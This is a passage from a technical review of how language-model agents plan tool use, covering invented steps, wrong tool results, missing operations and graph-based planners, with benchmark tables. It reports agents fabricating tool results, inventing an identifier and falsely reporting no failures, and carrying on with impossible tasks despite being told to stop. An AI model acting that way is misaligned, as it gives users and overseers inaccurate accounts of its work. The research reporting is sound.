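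All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since. Newer models may well refuse more reliably and write better complete plans, which would narrow the gap further.

### Whether agents notice the surprise

Seeing a result helps only if the agent notices when something is wrong with it. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested this with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and made a tool return either an error or a wrong result, either once or every time. The errors looked like ordinary ones, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable". The wrong results had the right format but went against common sense, such as a negative price, or Tokyo's weather in answer to a question about Beijing.

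If several tools could do the job, the fault affected whichever one the agent called first, so the agent couldn't avoid it by luck. If nothing else could do the job and the tool never recovered, the agent succeeded by stopping and reporting the problem.

The table shows the share of tasks that two of the models completed. In the rows marked "warned", the prompt for the failure tests also included a warning that tools might fail and advice to check whether each result made sense.

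| Model | No failure | Error once | Error every time | Wrong result once | Wrong result every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

Without the warning, these agents almost never coped with a wrong result, even though a person could have spotted it. They saw the result and carried on, as in the tray caption example, and this seriously weakens the argument for planning step by step. The warning helped a lot, so part of the problem is that agents don't look for bad results unless told to. But even the warned agents completed far fewer tasks than they did with working tools.

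Zhu and colleagues also measured how often agents recovered from the failures they encountered. With the warning, the nine models' average recovery rate was 81.4% for a single error and 38.1% for a permanent one. Recovery was 37 percentage points lower on average when the tool returned a wrong result instead of an error.

Success after a permanent error depended heavily on whether there was an obvious workaround. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 55% of these tasks when a step had a direct substitute, and in 23% to 24% on more complicated graphs, where one replacement might take several tools. In plain chains with no alternative, where it should have stopped and said so, it succeeded in 6%.

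Using a bigger model may not be enough to solve this. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points on tasks without failures but only 4.9 points in recovery. The trend is rough because it comes from six models, and models also improve in ways other than size.

Every agent in this test worked step by step. An executor that runs a complete plan without looking at the results would presumably handle wrong results no better. But a plan can include a check, such as "the price must be positive", that a program will run every time, whereas a step-by-step agent has to think to check at the right moment.

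### What step-by-step agents give up

A ReAct agent keeps everything it knows about the task in one growing history. Mao and colleagues argue that this history does not make clear which later steps need which earlier results, so early mistakes spread. Results from Sun and colleagues partly support this. GPT-4o chose the next action correctly 77.0% of the time early in a task, 73.7% in the middle and 67.7% late. It also declared the task finished too soon more often as the task went on, in 0.7% of early cases and 8.0% of late ones. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in the middle, so a longer history can help a strong model up to a point.

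Rereading the history is also expensive, as *As Expected?* (2026) notes. If the first prompt has p tokens and each step adds h more, an agent that makes n choices reads

n × p + h × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens in total. With p = 2,000 and h = 500, that is 11,000 tokens for four steps and 470,000 for forty. A planner that writes the whole plan reads its 2,000 tokens once. Storing the text that the model has already processed makes rereading cheaper, but not free.

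An agent that waits for each result before choosing its next action can do little in parallel. It can save time by choosing several actions at once, which works well for independent searches, like the three coastlines. When later actions depend on earlier ones, the agent is guessing again, and GPT-5's fall from 87.3% to 67.3% over three actions gives some idea of how much performance can suffer.

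An agent that takes steps as they come also gives its early choices little scrutiny. If it has to book a flight and a hotel for the same weekend, it may pay for the flight and then find that every hotel is full. A planner that lays out the whole task can put both searches before both payments and compare the total cost of different plans. When Sun and colleagues gave tools different prices in 106 planning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro wrote correct plans 91.2% of the time at an average cost of 12.5 units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 82.5% of the time at an average cost of 15.4 units.

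A critic can also find errors in a complete plan before an agent acts on it. The open model InternVL3.5-241B wrote correct complete plans for 22.0% of a set of tasks. After a critic pointed out its errors by type, 60.0% of its revised plans were correct. The same kind of criticism raised its next-step score only from 79.3% to 81.3%. When the model reviewed its own next steps without a critic, the score fell to 72.0% because it replaced correct choices with wrong ones.

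Sun and colleagues also had agents carry out the tasks. Three models worked on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools, and 200 from τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. Each model either started work directly or wrote a complete plan first. Planning first improved the score in five of the six comparisons. On ToolSandbox, which was scored out of 100, one model lost 1.6 points and the other two gained at most 3. On τ²-bench, the gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a stronger model criticised the plan and the agent revised it before starting, scores rose in all six comparisons, by a further 3.4 to 5.5 points on ToolSandbox and 0.03 to 0.07 on τ²-bench.

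## Invented steps: what happens when the planner does not know the operations

How often a planner invents steps such as "Transfer the pose" depends mainly on what information it has about the available operations. The first careful measurements of this were made in a simulated house.

### Plans for a simulated house

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked language models to plan household tasks such as making breakfast. They used VirtualHome, a simulator in which a virtual person carries out written steps. Its 42 basic actions, such as "walk" and "open", combine with objects to make 47,522 allowed steps. The researchers gave the models one worked example of a different task but no list of the allowed steps.

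Ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task, and the simulator tested whether the plan could run. To run, a plan had to use only allowed steps and meet their prerequisites, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. These are the averages for 88 tasks:

| Who wrote the plan | Judged correct | Could run |
|---|---|---|
| People, choosing from the simulator's own steps | 70.1% | 100% |
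| GPT-3 | 77.9% | 7.8% |
| GPT-3, with each step mapped to an allowed one | 66.1% | 73.1% |

People rated GPT-3's plans above human-written ones, but only about one in thirteen could run in the simulator. Some of the faulty steps were sensible but used wording the simulator didn't accept. GPT-3 might write "open TV" where the simulator needed "switch on TV", or "microwave the chocolate milk", which the simulator couldn't match to any action and object.

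Huang and colleagues fixed much of this by mapping each step to the nearest allowed one as the planner wrote it:

1. The planner proposes several wordings for the next step.
2. A second model turns each wording, and each allowed step, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
3. A program compares every wording with every allowed step and calculates

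   score = similarity of the two embeddings + β × the planner's confidence in the wording

   where β sets how much the confidence counts.
4. The program adds the allowed step with the highest score to the plan, and the planner reads that step before it writes the next one. If even the highest score is too low, the plan ends there.

"Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners" mapped each step the planner wrote to the most similar action the simulator allowed, and gave the planner a worked example that resembled the task. More plans could then run, but fewer were correct. The mapping handled compound steps badly, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and some plans ended early because the simulator lacked an action the task needed. In the paper's most quoted result, for a 2021 OpenAI model for writing code, the share of plans that could run rose from 18% to 79%, while the share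 of correct plans fell from 64.9% to 54.9%.

These figures are now out of date. Later the same year, *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) reported improvements of 310% in executability and 147% in correctness over an earlier method in the same simulator.

### Planning with and without the list

*Plan or Retrieve First?* (Zhang, Surana and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 500 requests and a pool of 46,984 API calls. In one version, the planner was given no list of operations and made up the tools it needed, such as `news_article_search_api`. A program then matched each one to the real operation with the closest embedding, much as Huang and colleagues had done.

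For requests that a single service could handle, the closest real operation appeared in the reference solution 40.6% of the time. For requests that needed services from different categories, it did so 24.8% of the time. On single-service requests, the average similarity score was 0.874 for right matches and 0.872 for wrong ones, so a minimum score couldn't have filtered out the wrong matches.

When the planner had a shortlist of real operations, 96.6% to 100% of the operations it chose were on the list. Listing the real operations therefore stops nearly all invented names, even without an enforced output format like the one in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*. But when the shortlist contained none of the operations the request needed, the planner refused in only 26% to 47% of cases, and in most of the others it chose wrong operations. An incomplete shortlist also made TaReD's agent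 fail some tasks.

A planner that has the tool list can still choose the wrong tool because it expects certain names. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave six models 300 requests without a tool list and sampled ten answers to each. On average, a model's most frequent tool name for a request appeared in 61% to 78% of its answers. In a separate test, they supplied the list but renamed the correct tool, for example from `book_flight` to `trip_reservation`, without changing its description or inputs. Four recent strong models chose a wrong or nonexistent tool for 3.9% to 8.6% of requests with the original names and 19.6% to 31.4% after the renaming.

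Qi and colleagues count invented names and wrong choices together, so the share of invented names must be lower than their combined figure. Invented names do occur in real software, though. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites public bug reports of "ghost tools", calls to tools that aren't on the agent's list and often belong to a related library.

Telling a model not to invent tools may do little. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that required a tool but supplied no tools. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B made up a tool or its result 34.8% of the time. After training that rewarded it for reasoning before it called tools, the rate rose to 90.2%, while similar training without the reasoning step raised it only to 41.4%. When the prompt told the reasoning version not to use any tools it hadn't been given, the rate fell only to 87.5%. Qwen3-32B did much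 better, making something up 5.1% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 8.8% with it on.

### When a needed operation is missing

Even a planner that knows the whole pool may get a request that the pool can't satisfy. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when this happens. The study had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt tasks from four benchmarks that give the agent a fixed set of tools. If a tool appeared in every successful run of a task, the researchers treated it as essential and removed it, which produced 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. Two people checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. In 8 of the 15 exceptions, another tool could do the same job.

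Cheng and colleagues tested agents on four benchmarks, including τ-bench, and told them to judge first whether the task was possible. If a required tool was missing, the agent was supposed to reply with STOP and the reason, and not try a workaround. The table shows how often each model carried on anyway.

| Model | Carried on, average of the four benchmarks | Carried on, τ-bench | Tokens used when it stopped | Tokens used when it carried on and failed |
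|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 35.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 25.2% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 67.3% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 78.5% | 3,600 | 9,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 93.5% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 99.1% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 86.0% | 2,400 | 8,700 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 91.6% | 2,500 | 8,600 |
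| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 97.2% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

These are poor results for agents that had just been told to look for this problem. They fit the range that Sun and colleagues found when they removed a necessary tool from each task, where refusal rates ranged from 2% to 75% across twelve models.

Turning on reasoning lowered the rate by 14.6 points for both Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest Qwen model. The improvements in the two smaller models complicate the finding from Yin and colleagues.

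Using separate models to plan and execute appeared to help much more. These pairs carried on with only 2.6% to 19.6% of the impossible tasks. The best pair had Qwen3.5-122B as its planner, although that model carried on 57.8% of the time when it worked alone. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the capabilities a task needs before any tool runs, which exposes missing ones early. But they tested the pairs only on impossible tasks, so it is unknown how many possible tasks the pairs would also have refused. A planner that refused every request would score a perfect 0% on this test.

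Some agents that carried on still gave the right answer. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 such runs, and in 91 the agent had called none of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks.

### How an invented step affects later ones

Suppose a model writes a program that reads a file of orders, filters it, stores it in a database, and exports a count of orders per customer. If the second step imports a library that doesn't exist, the program stops with an error and the later steps get no data. If the first step produces a column called `order_id` and the fourth reads `OrderID`, each step can look correct by itself, and the mistake may stay hidden until the fourth step runs.

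Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, measured such faults on 300 data-processing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, writing whole programs freely, failed on 98 of them. These are the approximate shares of each cause:

| What went wrong in GPT-4.1's programs | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| A column of counts had a name other than the expected "count" | 45% |
| The program expected columns that the file didn't have | 20% |
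| The program used outdated library calls | 15% |
| The program imported a nonexistent library or misused a real one | 12% |
| The name of a piece of data changed between steps | 8% |

Mismatched names therefore caused far more failures than invented libraries did. They can also be harder to notice, because a program that calls the column "occurrences" finishes without an error.

An invented value can also go unnoticed. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that analysed quality problems in a factory. When a user asked about the bonding station, the agent made up a plausible identifier for it. The query returned no records, and the agent reported that the station had no failures, when it actually had the highest rate of quality reports on the line that week. In a test of 72 tool calls that accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented 43% of the identifiers. A check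 against the pool of operations wouldn't have caught any of these, because the operation itself existed.

Sometimes the agent invents the result as well. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) looked at runs that ended in a wrong answer and found made-up tool use in 0% to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. This happened partly because some models wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, and the surrounding software accepted the answer before the tool had run.

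Visible errors also take time to fix. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, studied 4,398 runs of a coding agent. Of its 120,801 calls, 9,595 (7.9%) relied on a false assumption about its environment, usually that a missing file, folder, module or function existed. When the agent recovered from such a failed command, it typically took 3 steps and 22,400 tokens before a retry worked. In 30.3% of cases it never retried the command.

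### Why small error rates add up

As with exact-match accuracy, the chance that a whole plan can run falls with its length. If each of n steps can run with probability p, independently, the plan can run with probability

pⁿ

If each step in a ten-step plan independently has a 95% chance of being one that can run, the whole plan can run with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so about four plans in ten contain at least one step that can't run. For 90% of ten-step plans to run, each step would need about a 99% chance.

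In Huang and colleagues' results, GPT-3's original plans averaged 9.7 steps and 7.8% of the plans could run, which corresponds to a success rate of about 77% per step. With the mapping, the plans averaged 7.4 steps and 73.1% could run, or about 96% per step. So most of GPT-3's original steps may have been fine even though few of its original plans could run.

The 60% figure assumes that faults are independent, which is only an approximation. At 95% per step, ten-step plans contain half a faulty step on average, however the faults are spread. The share of plans that run could be as low as 50%, if no plan had more than one fault, or as high as 95%, if all the faults fell in the same 5% of plans.

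Real faults seem to cluster in some runs. The coding agent that Shan and colleagues studied made about 27 calls per run. Only 43.9% of runs contained a fault, and those runs averaged five faults each. If each call had independently had a 7.9% chance of being faulty, about 90% of runs of that length would have contained a fault. Differences in run length probably account for part of the gap. An agent that is wrong about where a project keeps its files can also easily make the same mistake in several calls.

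Earlier steps also influence later ones. When Huang and colleagues let GPT-3 finish a whole plan before they mapped its steps, 40.1% of plans could run, compared with 73.1% when it read each mapped step before writing the next. The risk also varies between steps, because a planner is more likely to invent an operation for an unusual part of a request than for a web search. The 60% is therefore a useful warning about long plans but a poor prediction for any particular system.

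### Could the agent build the missing operation?

An invented step such as "Transfer the pose" is a request for a new operation if a coding agent can build the tool it describes. The evidence only partly supports this.

An invented step can help find a tool that already exists. For requests that needed several services in one category, Zhang and colleagues found 14% of the necessary operations by searching with the user's own words and 19% by searching with the planner's invented tools. For example, a request for a trip to London may involve hotels, currency and the traveller's internet address. Searching with the whole request found mostly hotels, while the planner invented a separate tool for each part.

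The advantage reversed for requests to a single service, where searching with the user's own words found 37% of the operations and searching with invented tools found 29%. The planner's wording often dropped a useful name. For example, a request for news about crime in Germany became a general news search, which missed a service called German Police and Crime News Live. The extra planning call raised token use by between 75% and 104%. For requests to several services, searching with the user's words did as well as searching with invented tools if it returned ten results instead of five, though the planner then had twice as many operations to read.

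Building a new operation is harder than choosing an existing one. Harikumar compared free programming with a planner that could only choose from a catalogue of 25 tested operations and connect them. With the small model GPT-4o mini as its planner, the catalogue system completed 92.7% of the tasks. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote their own programs, completed 67% and 62%.

This comparison favours the catalogue, since Harikumar designed the tasks to suit it. The catalogue's counting operation always names its column "count", which is the name the tests required. If GPT-4.1's failures over that name had counted as successes, it would have completed about 82% of the tasks. The models also could not correct their programs after an error, as a real coding agent could, and newer models would presumably do better. Still, the results suggest that a first draft of new code is less reliable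 than a tested operation that does the same job. For a task outside the catalogue, though, a program written from scratch would at least have some chance of working.

An agent that writes its own tools can also invent their dependencies. About 42% of the faulty calls in Shan and colleagues' study involved Python modules, functions or similar names that weren't available. These mistakes tend to show up as soon as the code runs, so they are easier to fix than a wrong identifier that returns an empty result.

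An agent that can write code can supply some missing operations but not others. Cheng and colleagues quote a refusal from a model that had no tool for generating a type of random identifier, which a coding agent could have done in one line. Their main example is a task that needs a payment service the agent can't use. The agent could write a function called `pay`, but that wouldn't give it access to anybody's account. They accept that their method suits only fixed sets of tools, since an agent that can find tools elsewhere might complete some of the tasks they call impossible.

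A system can also pass the request on to a person. In PlanCompiler, the planner can attach a warning that an operation is missing from the catalogue, but the program ignores these warnings when it checks the plan. A developer could collect the warnings to find operations worth adding.

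## Incoherent routes: why valid steps are joined wrongly

A planner that has the list of operations rarely invents one, but it can still connect real operations incorrectly, for example by passing the boy's pose to Text-to-Image, which accepts only text. In nearly every test so far, planners have been better at choosing operations than at connecting them, though part of the gap comes from how the scores are calculated.

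### The gap between choosing and connecting

In the founding 2024 study, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo, then one of the strongest models, a list of operations, one worked example and a request. They asked it for the steps, the operations and the links. They used 500 test requests for each pool of operations below. The largest pool, UltraTool, covers travel and other everyday services.

| Pool | Operations in the pool | Node F1 | Link F1 | Node F1 squared | Right set of operations |
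|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 23 | 0.776 | 0.522 | 0.602 | 33.7% |
| Multimedia | 40 | 0.883 | 0.694 | 0.780 | 60.6% |
| Daily Life | 40 | 0.974 | 0.846 | 0.948 | 86.8% |
| UltraTool | 260 | 0.695 | 0.418 | 0.484 | 28.2% |

The last column shows the looser accuracy measure, which ignores the links. Even by this measure, GPT-4-turbo got only a third of the Hugging Face plans completely right.

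The squared column helps explain the gap, because a link counts only if both of its ends are right. On the Hugging Face pool, if each operation independently had a 0.776 chance of being right, both ends of a link would be right about 0.602 of the time, so wrong operations alone would lower link F1 to roughly 0.60. The remaining fall, to 0.522, comes from correct operations that the planner joined wrongly or didn't join at all. This remainder is between 0.07 and 0.10 across the four pools. It is a rough estimate, because F1 isn't a probability and errors tend to cluster. Clustering would leave more links with two correct ends, so bad connections would account for more of the gap.

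In Daily Life, the odd case, GPT-4-turbo chose almost all the right services, so most of its link errors are connection errors. But any service on that map may follow any other, so some of these may be harmless differences in order.

Wu and colleagues also found that planners with higher hallucination ratios had lower planning scores, and that hallucination rose when the pool grew from 23 operations to 260. The two pools aren't entirely comparable, because about 44% of the possible ordered pairs on the Hugging Face map are links, but fewer than 1% are on the UltraTool map, where a link exists only if some plan in the dataset used it. A planner that joined operations at random would therefore invent far more links on the larger map without being any worse at planning.

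### What a transformer could do, and what training teaches it

Wu and colleagues also offer a theory of why language models connect operations badly, in which planning means finding a route on the operation graph.

Computers often solve route problems by dynamic programming, which builds the answer up in rounds. To find the shortest route from a starting point, a program keeps the best distance found so far for every node and updates it in each round:

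distance to B = the smallest value of (distance to A + length of A → B), over all links A → B

After k rounds, the distances are right for every node whose shortest route has at most k links.

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads a map as text, such as a list of links. In each of its layers, every word or symbol can draw on others through attention. Wu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of layers can carry out one round of dynamic programming on such a list. In their construction, the network copies each node's current distance to every place where the list mentions that node, adds the length of the link, and then picks the smallest result for each node. The design of the network therefore doesn't rule out correct planning, though more rounds need proportionally more layers.

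They then identify two practical obstacles. The first is that the order in which a map's nodes and links are listed doesn't change the map, but a model trained on ordinary language has learned that order matters. In experiments repeated 30 times, models failed on graph problems after the nodes were reordered. The second is that attention in trained models is usually sparse, so each word draws heavily on only a few others. A node with many links appears many times in the list, and the network has to combine all those mentions. If each word can draw on only a fixed number of others, there are maps on which no network of fixed size can complete even one round.

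Training causes a further problem. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and Wu and colleagues work out what this teaches a model that sees only example routes. Suppose its prediction depends on the current node v and the destination t. After training, its probability of going to node u next is

(training routes to t that went from v to u) / (training routes to t that went on from v)

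This is a frequency, and the most frequent next step may not be the right one. If no training route to t passed through v, both counts are zero, and training does not determine the prediction.

In their example, a model is trained on two routes, a → b → c and b → c → d, and is then asked for a route from a to d. A person would join the two and answer a → b → c → d. The model has never seen a route to d that passes through a, so it hasn't learned what to do at a when the destination is d.

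The pose request fits this example. Let a be Pose Detection, b Pose-to-Image, c Image-to-Text and d Text-to-Speech. One user in the training data wanted a new picture in a given pose with a written caption, which is a → b → c. Another already had the pose and wanted a spoken description of the new picture, which is b → c → d. The pose request needs the full route from a to d. A model that learned only frequencies would continue correctly from Pose-to-Image, but could output anything after Pose Detection.

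The theorem shows that training doesn't guarantee the right answer, not that the model will get it wrong. A real planner also takes the request as input, and it has learned from other text that a tool that draws from a pose is likely to follow one that detects a pose. The argument about written maps also can't explain all the errors in the table, because the prompt for that test had a place for the operations but none for a list of links.

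Later results suggest that some models read written graphs badly. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-Based Agents*, tested a method that writes the graph into the prompt. On the Hugging Face pool, it lowered the link F1 of Qwen3-235B from 0.478 to 0.286 and that of DeepSeek-V3 from 0.538 to 0.358, though some much smaller models did better with the written graph.

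### Choosing each operation from the last one's neighbours

Wu and colleagues propose taking the connections away from the language model. It still splits the request into steps in plain words, and a graph neural network, a small network that works directly on a graph, matches the steps to operations:

1. A small text model turns each step and each operation's description into an embedding.
2. The graph network mixes each operation's embedding with those of its neighbours on the map, so that the embedding also reflects what the operation connects to.
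3. For the first step, a program picks the operation from the whole pool whose embedding fits best.
4. For every later step, it picks the best fit among the neighbours of the operation it has just chosen.

In symbols, the choice for step i is

vᵢ = the operation v in N(vᵢ₋₁) with the largest hᵥ · xᵢ

where N(vᵢ₋₁) is the set of neighbours of the previous choice, hᵥ is the embedding of operation v, and xᵢ is the embedding of the step.

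If the first choice is Pose Detection, the program can't choose Text-to-Image next, because no link leads there, and it can't invent a step either. The simplest version needs no training. A trained version learned from 3,000 example plans in about three minutes, while fine-tuning a language model on the same examples took 10 to 20 hours.

The table shows how often each language model found the right set of operations, alone and with the trained network:

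| Language model | Hugging Face, alone | Hugging Face, with network | UltraTool, alone | UltraTool, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 14.3% | 26.6% | 26.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 29.0% | 35.1% | 25.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 33.7% | 34.1% | 28.2% | 37.2% |

On the small pool, the network helped the weaker models a good deal but barely helped GPT-4-turbo. Wu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4-turbo on similar planning data, and that their own text model may have been too weak to interpret GPT-4-turbo's steps. On the 260-operation pool, GPT-4-turbo gained nine points with the network.

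The larger gain was on UltraTool, whose map has 611 links for 260 operations, or about 2.3 leading out of each. Once the network has the first operation, it chooses the next from two or three candidates on average instead of 260. The links also came from the dataset's own plans, apparently including those in the test, so the map already contained much of the answer. This may be why CodeLlama-13B outperformed GPT-4-turbo, a much stronger model. A company that mapped its services by their inputs and outputs would have many more links, and probably a smaller gain.

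The method can also carry a mistake into later steps. In one failed case, the language model wrote "Segment the image and identify the tabular data" as a single step, although it needed two operations. The network chose Tabular Classification instead of Image Segmentation. The next correct operation may not be a neighbour of a wrong one, so the program can become unable to return to the correct route.

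Keeping several routes open is one way to reduce this risk. Wu and colleagues tested a search that kept the two best candidates at each step and had the language model pick the best complete route at the end. With GPT-4-turbo on the Hugging Face pool, the search took 270 seconds per request, ten times as long as plain planning, and did not improve node F1. Sometimes GPT-4-turbo found the correct route during the search but then chose another.

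### Legal links, wrong plan

*GRAFT*, from May 2026, shows how little a legal route guarantees. Its tests used three small open models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. One measure was the share of planned links that are on the operation graph. Another was the share of plans whose whole sequence matched the reference. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Method | Hugging Face, legal links | Hugging Face, whole plan matches | UltraTool, legal links | UltraTool, whole plan matches |
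|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain planning | 64% | 8.7% | 45% | 4.9% |
| Wu and colleagues' network | 100% | 18.4% | 100% | 16.8% |
| ToolGen | 96% | 57.2% | 92% | 58.6% |
| GRAFT | 99% | 62.4% | 95% | 65.2% |

With Wu and colleagues' method, every link was valid for every model and pool, but only 6% to 38% of the plans matched the reference. A plan can use only valid links and still do a different job from the one the user asked for, like the plan that describes a stick figure aloud.

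The earlier method ToolGen gives every operation its own token and trains the model to write plans with those tokens. It doesn't train the model on the map directly, but more than 90% of its links on these two pools were legal, and it matched about three times as many plans as the graph network. The model seems to have learned from example plans which operations go together as well as which ones users want. GRAFT also trains the model to predict each operation's successors on the map. Without that training, the share of matching Hugging Face plans fell by only about two points, from 62.4% to 60.3%.

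Training the model on its own mistakes mattered most. A model usually learns to plan from correct examples, but in use it has to continue from whatever it has just written. After choosing a wrong operation, it is in a situation it never saw in training, so its next choice is likely to be wrong too. In GRAFT, the model writes its own plan during training. At each point, a frozen copy of the model, which is also given the subtasks and the reference plan, shows which next operation would be better.

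GRAFT and ToolGen both learned from thousands of plans like those in the test. Part of their lead over untrained planning therefore comes from learning patterns specific to each dataset, and a designer with a new pool and no example plans couldn't expect the same scores.

### Larger models, merges and loops

Zhao and colleagues (October 2026) tested Vicuna and CodeLlama at two sizes each, and the much larger Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. They added requests whose plans aren't simple chains. In a merge, one operation needs the results of two branches. In a loop, a later result can require repeating an earlier step, such as rewriting a narration that doesn't match the video. These loops represent a limited number of revisions, so they don't leave two steps waiting for each other forever.

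The larger models still chose operations much better than they connected them, even with plain prompting:

| Model and pool | Node F1 | Link F1 | Node F1 squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, Hugging Face | 0.736 | 0.478 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-235B, Multimedia | 0.771 | 0.575 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Hugging Face | 0.764 | 0.538 | 0.584 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Multimedia | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.602 |

For these models, wrong operations explain most of the gap, leaving only 0.02 to 0.06 for bad connections. This remainder is smaller than GPT-4-turbo's, although the requests included merges and loops.

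Wu and colleagues' method now mostly did worse than plain prompting. With Qwen3-235B on the Hugging Face pool, it lowered node F1 from 0.736 to 0.620 and link F1 from 0.478 to 0.313. Its link scores suggest that when a model already chooses fairly well, replacing its choices with those of a small text model makes the results worse. Zhao and colleagues report identical scores for this method and the written-map method on the Daily Life pool, for both large models. One of the two sets of scores may be an error, so the comparison on that pool is unreliable.

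Their own method, TopoPlanner, treats a whole merge or loop on the map as a single unit. It finds the units that fit the request and keeps each unit's operations and links together. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 were available only through an API, so each model proposed operations and links, and a local program used the map to select from them. This raised Qwen3-235B's link F1 on the Hugging Face pool to 0.606.

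Merges were still hard. Across 804 test cases, TopoPlanner with the 7B models found 40% to 41% of the links that lead into a merge or that reuse one result in several places. In a separate test with CodeLlama-7B, it put every necessary pair of operations in the right order in 33% of the Hugging Face plans and 49% of the Multimedia plans.

Zhao and colleagues also removed links from the map before training and testing. With half the links gone, node F1 on the Hugging Face pool fell only from 0.834 to 0.805, while link F1 fell from 0.596 to 0.316. So the names and descriptions are nearly enough to choose operations, but connecting them depends on the map. Some of the fall in link F1 may come from the scoring, though, because TopoPlanner writes only a list of operations and the test procedure works out the links afterwards.

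### Plans outside the tool benchmarks

The tests above mostly use the same few pools. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range with its benchmark, WorFBench. The 2,146 test tasks include API calls, reasoning problems, simulated household jobs and shopping, and how-to questions, such as how to pack a bag for a long flight. The planner gets the task and a list of possible actions. It writes numbered steps in plain words, then the links between them.

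WorFBench scores each plan twice. The chain score looks for the longest run of steps in a correct order. The graph score looks for the largest group of steps whose links to one another are the same in the plan and the reference. If that group has k steps,

graph score = 2k / (steps in the plan + steps in the reference)

| Model | Chain score | Graph score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.673 | 0.525 |
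| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.667 | 0.525 |
| o1-preview | 0.667 | 0.516 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 0.672 | 0.505 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.646 | 0.496 |

These are the five strongest of the nineteen models tested, of which four were closed and fifteen open. All nineteen scored lower on graphs than on chains, by about 14 to 20 points out of 100. o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, led on reasoning problems but had no advantage overall.

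Qiao and colleagues then gave the models the correct steps and asked only for the links between them. The graph scores rose noticeably but remained unsatisfactory. This is some of the clearest evidence that linking steps is difficult in itself, since the models did not have to choose the steps.

They also read GPT-4's worst plans and found four kinds of fault: steps that were too coarse, steps that were too vague, wrong links between correct steps, and output in the wrong format. They blame most of these on missing knowledge of the environment. For example, o1-preview's plan for delivering a cool potato relied on finding one in a fridge and included no step for cooling one.

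Training helped mainly on familiar kinds of task. Training on about 18,000 examples raised the graph score of Qwen-2-7B, a small model, from 0.437 to 0.704 on tasks like those in its training data. On unfamiliar database tasks, its score rose only from 0.397 to 0.487, below the 0.544 that GPT-4 scored without this training. This is consistent with the theory's prediction that models partly learn frequent sequences.

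### When the reference is only one of several right answers

Like the pose plan with Visual Question Answering, a good plan can lose marks just for differing from the reference. One of WorFBench's own examples shows how much this can matter. The user wants to check whether two email addresses are disposable and to get the mail-server records for each. The reference has four steps:

- check the first address, then get its records
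- check the second address, then get its records

The request doesn't make the records depend on the check. A planner that ran all four steps at once would do the job correctly and probably faster. Its chain score would be 1, because it has all the steps and can list them in an accepted order. Its graph score would be 0.5, because the largest group of steps with matching links contains half of them. A correct plan would then show a 50-point gap between "ordering" and "connecting".

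Qiao and colleagues match steps by meaning, so different wording is usually fine, and their chain score accepts up to 20 valid orders of the reference graph. But each task still has only one reference graph. GPT-4 wrote the links, and the researchers discarded almost 30% of the candidates because the graph didn't agree with the known order of the steps. They also checked the test set by hand. These checks removed many bad references but added no alternatives. GPT-4 scored only 0.525 against references it had largely written with the solutions in view. Some of the shortfall is poor planning without the solution, and some may be plans that differ from the reference but are acceptable.

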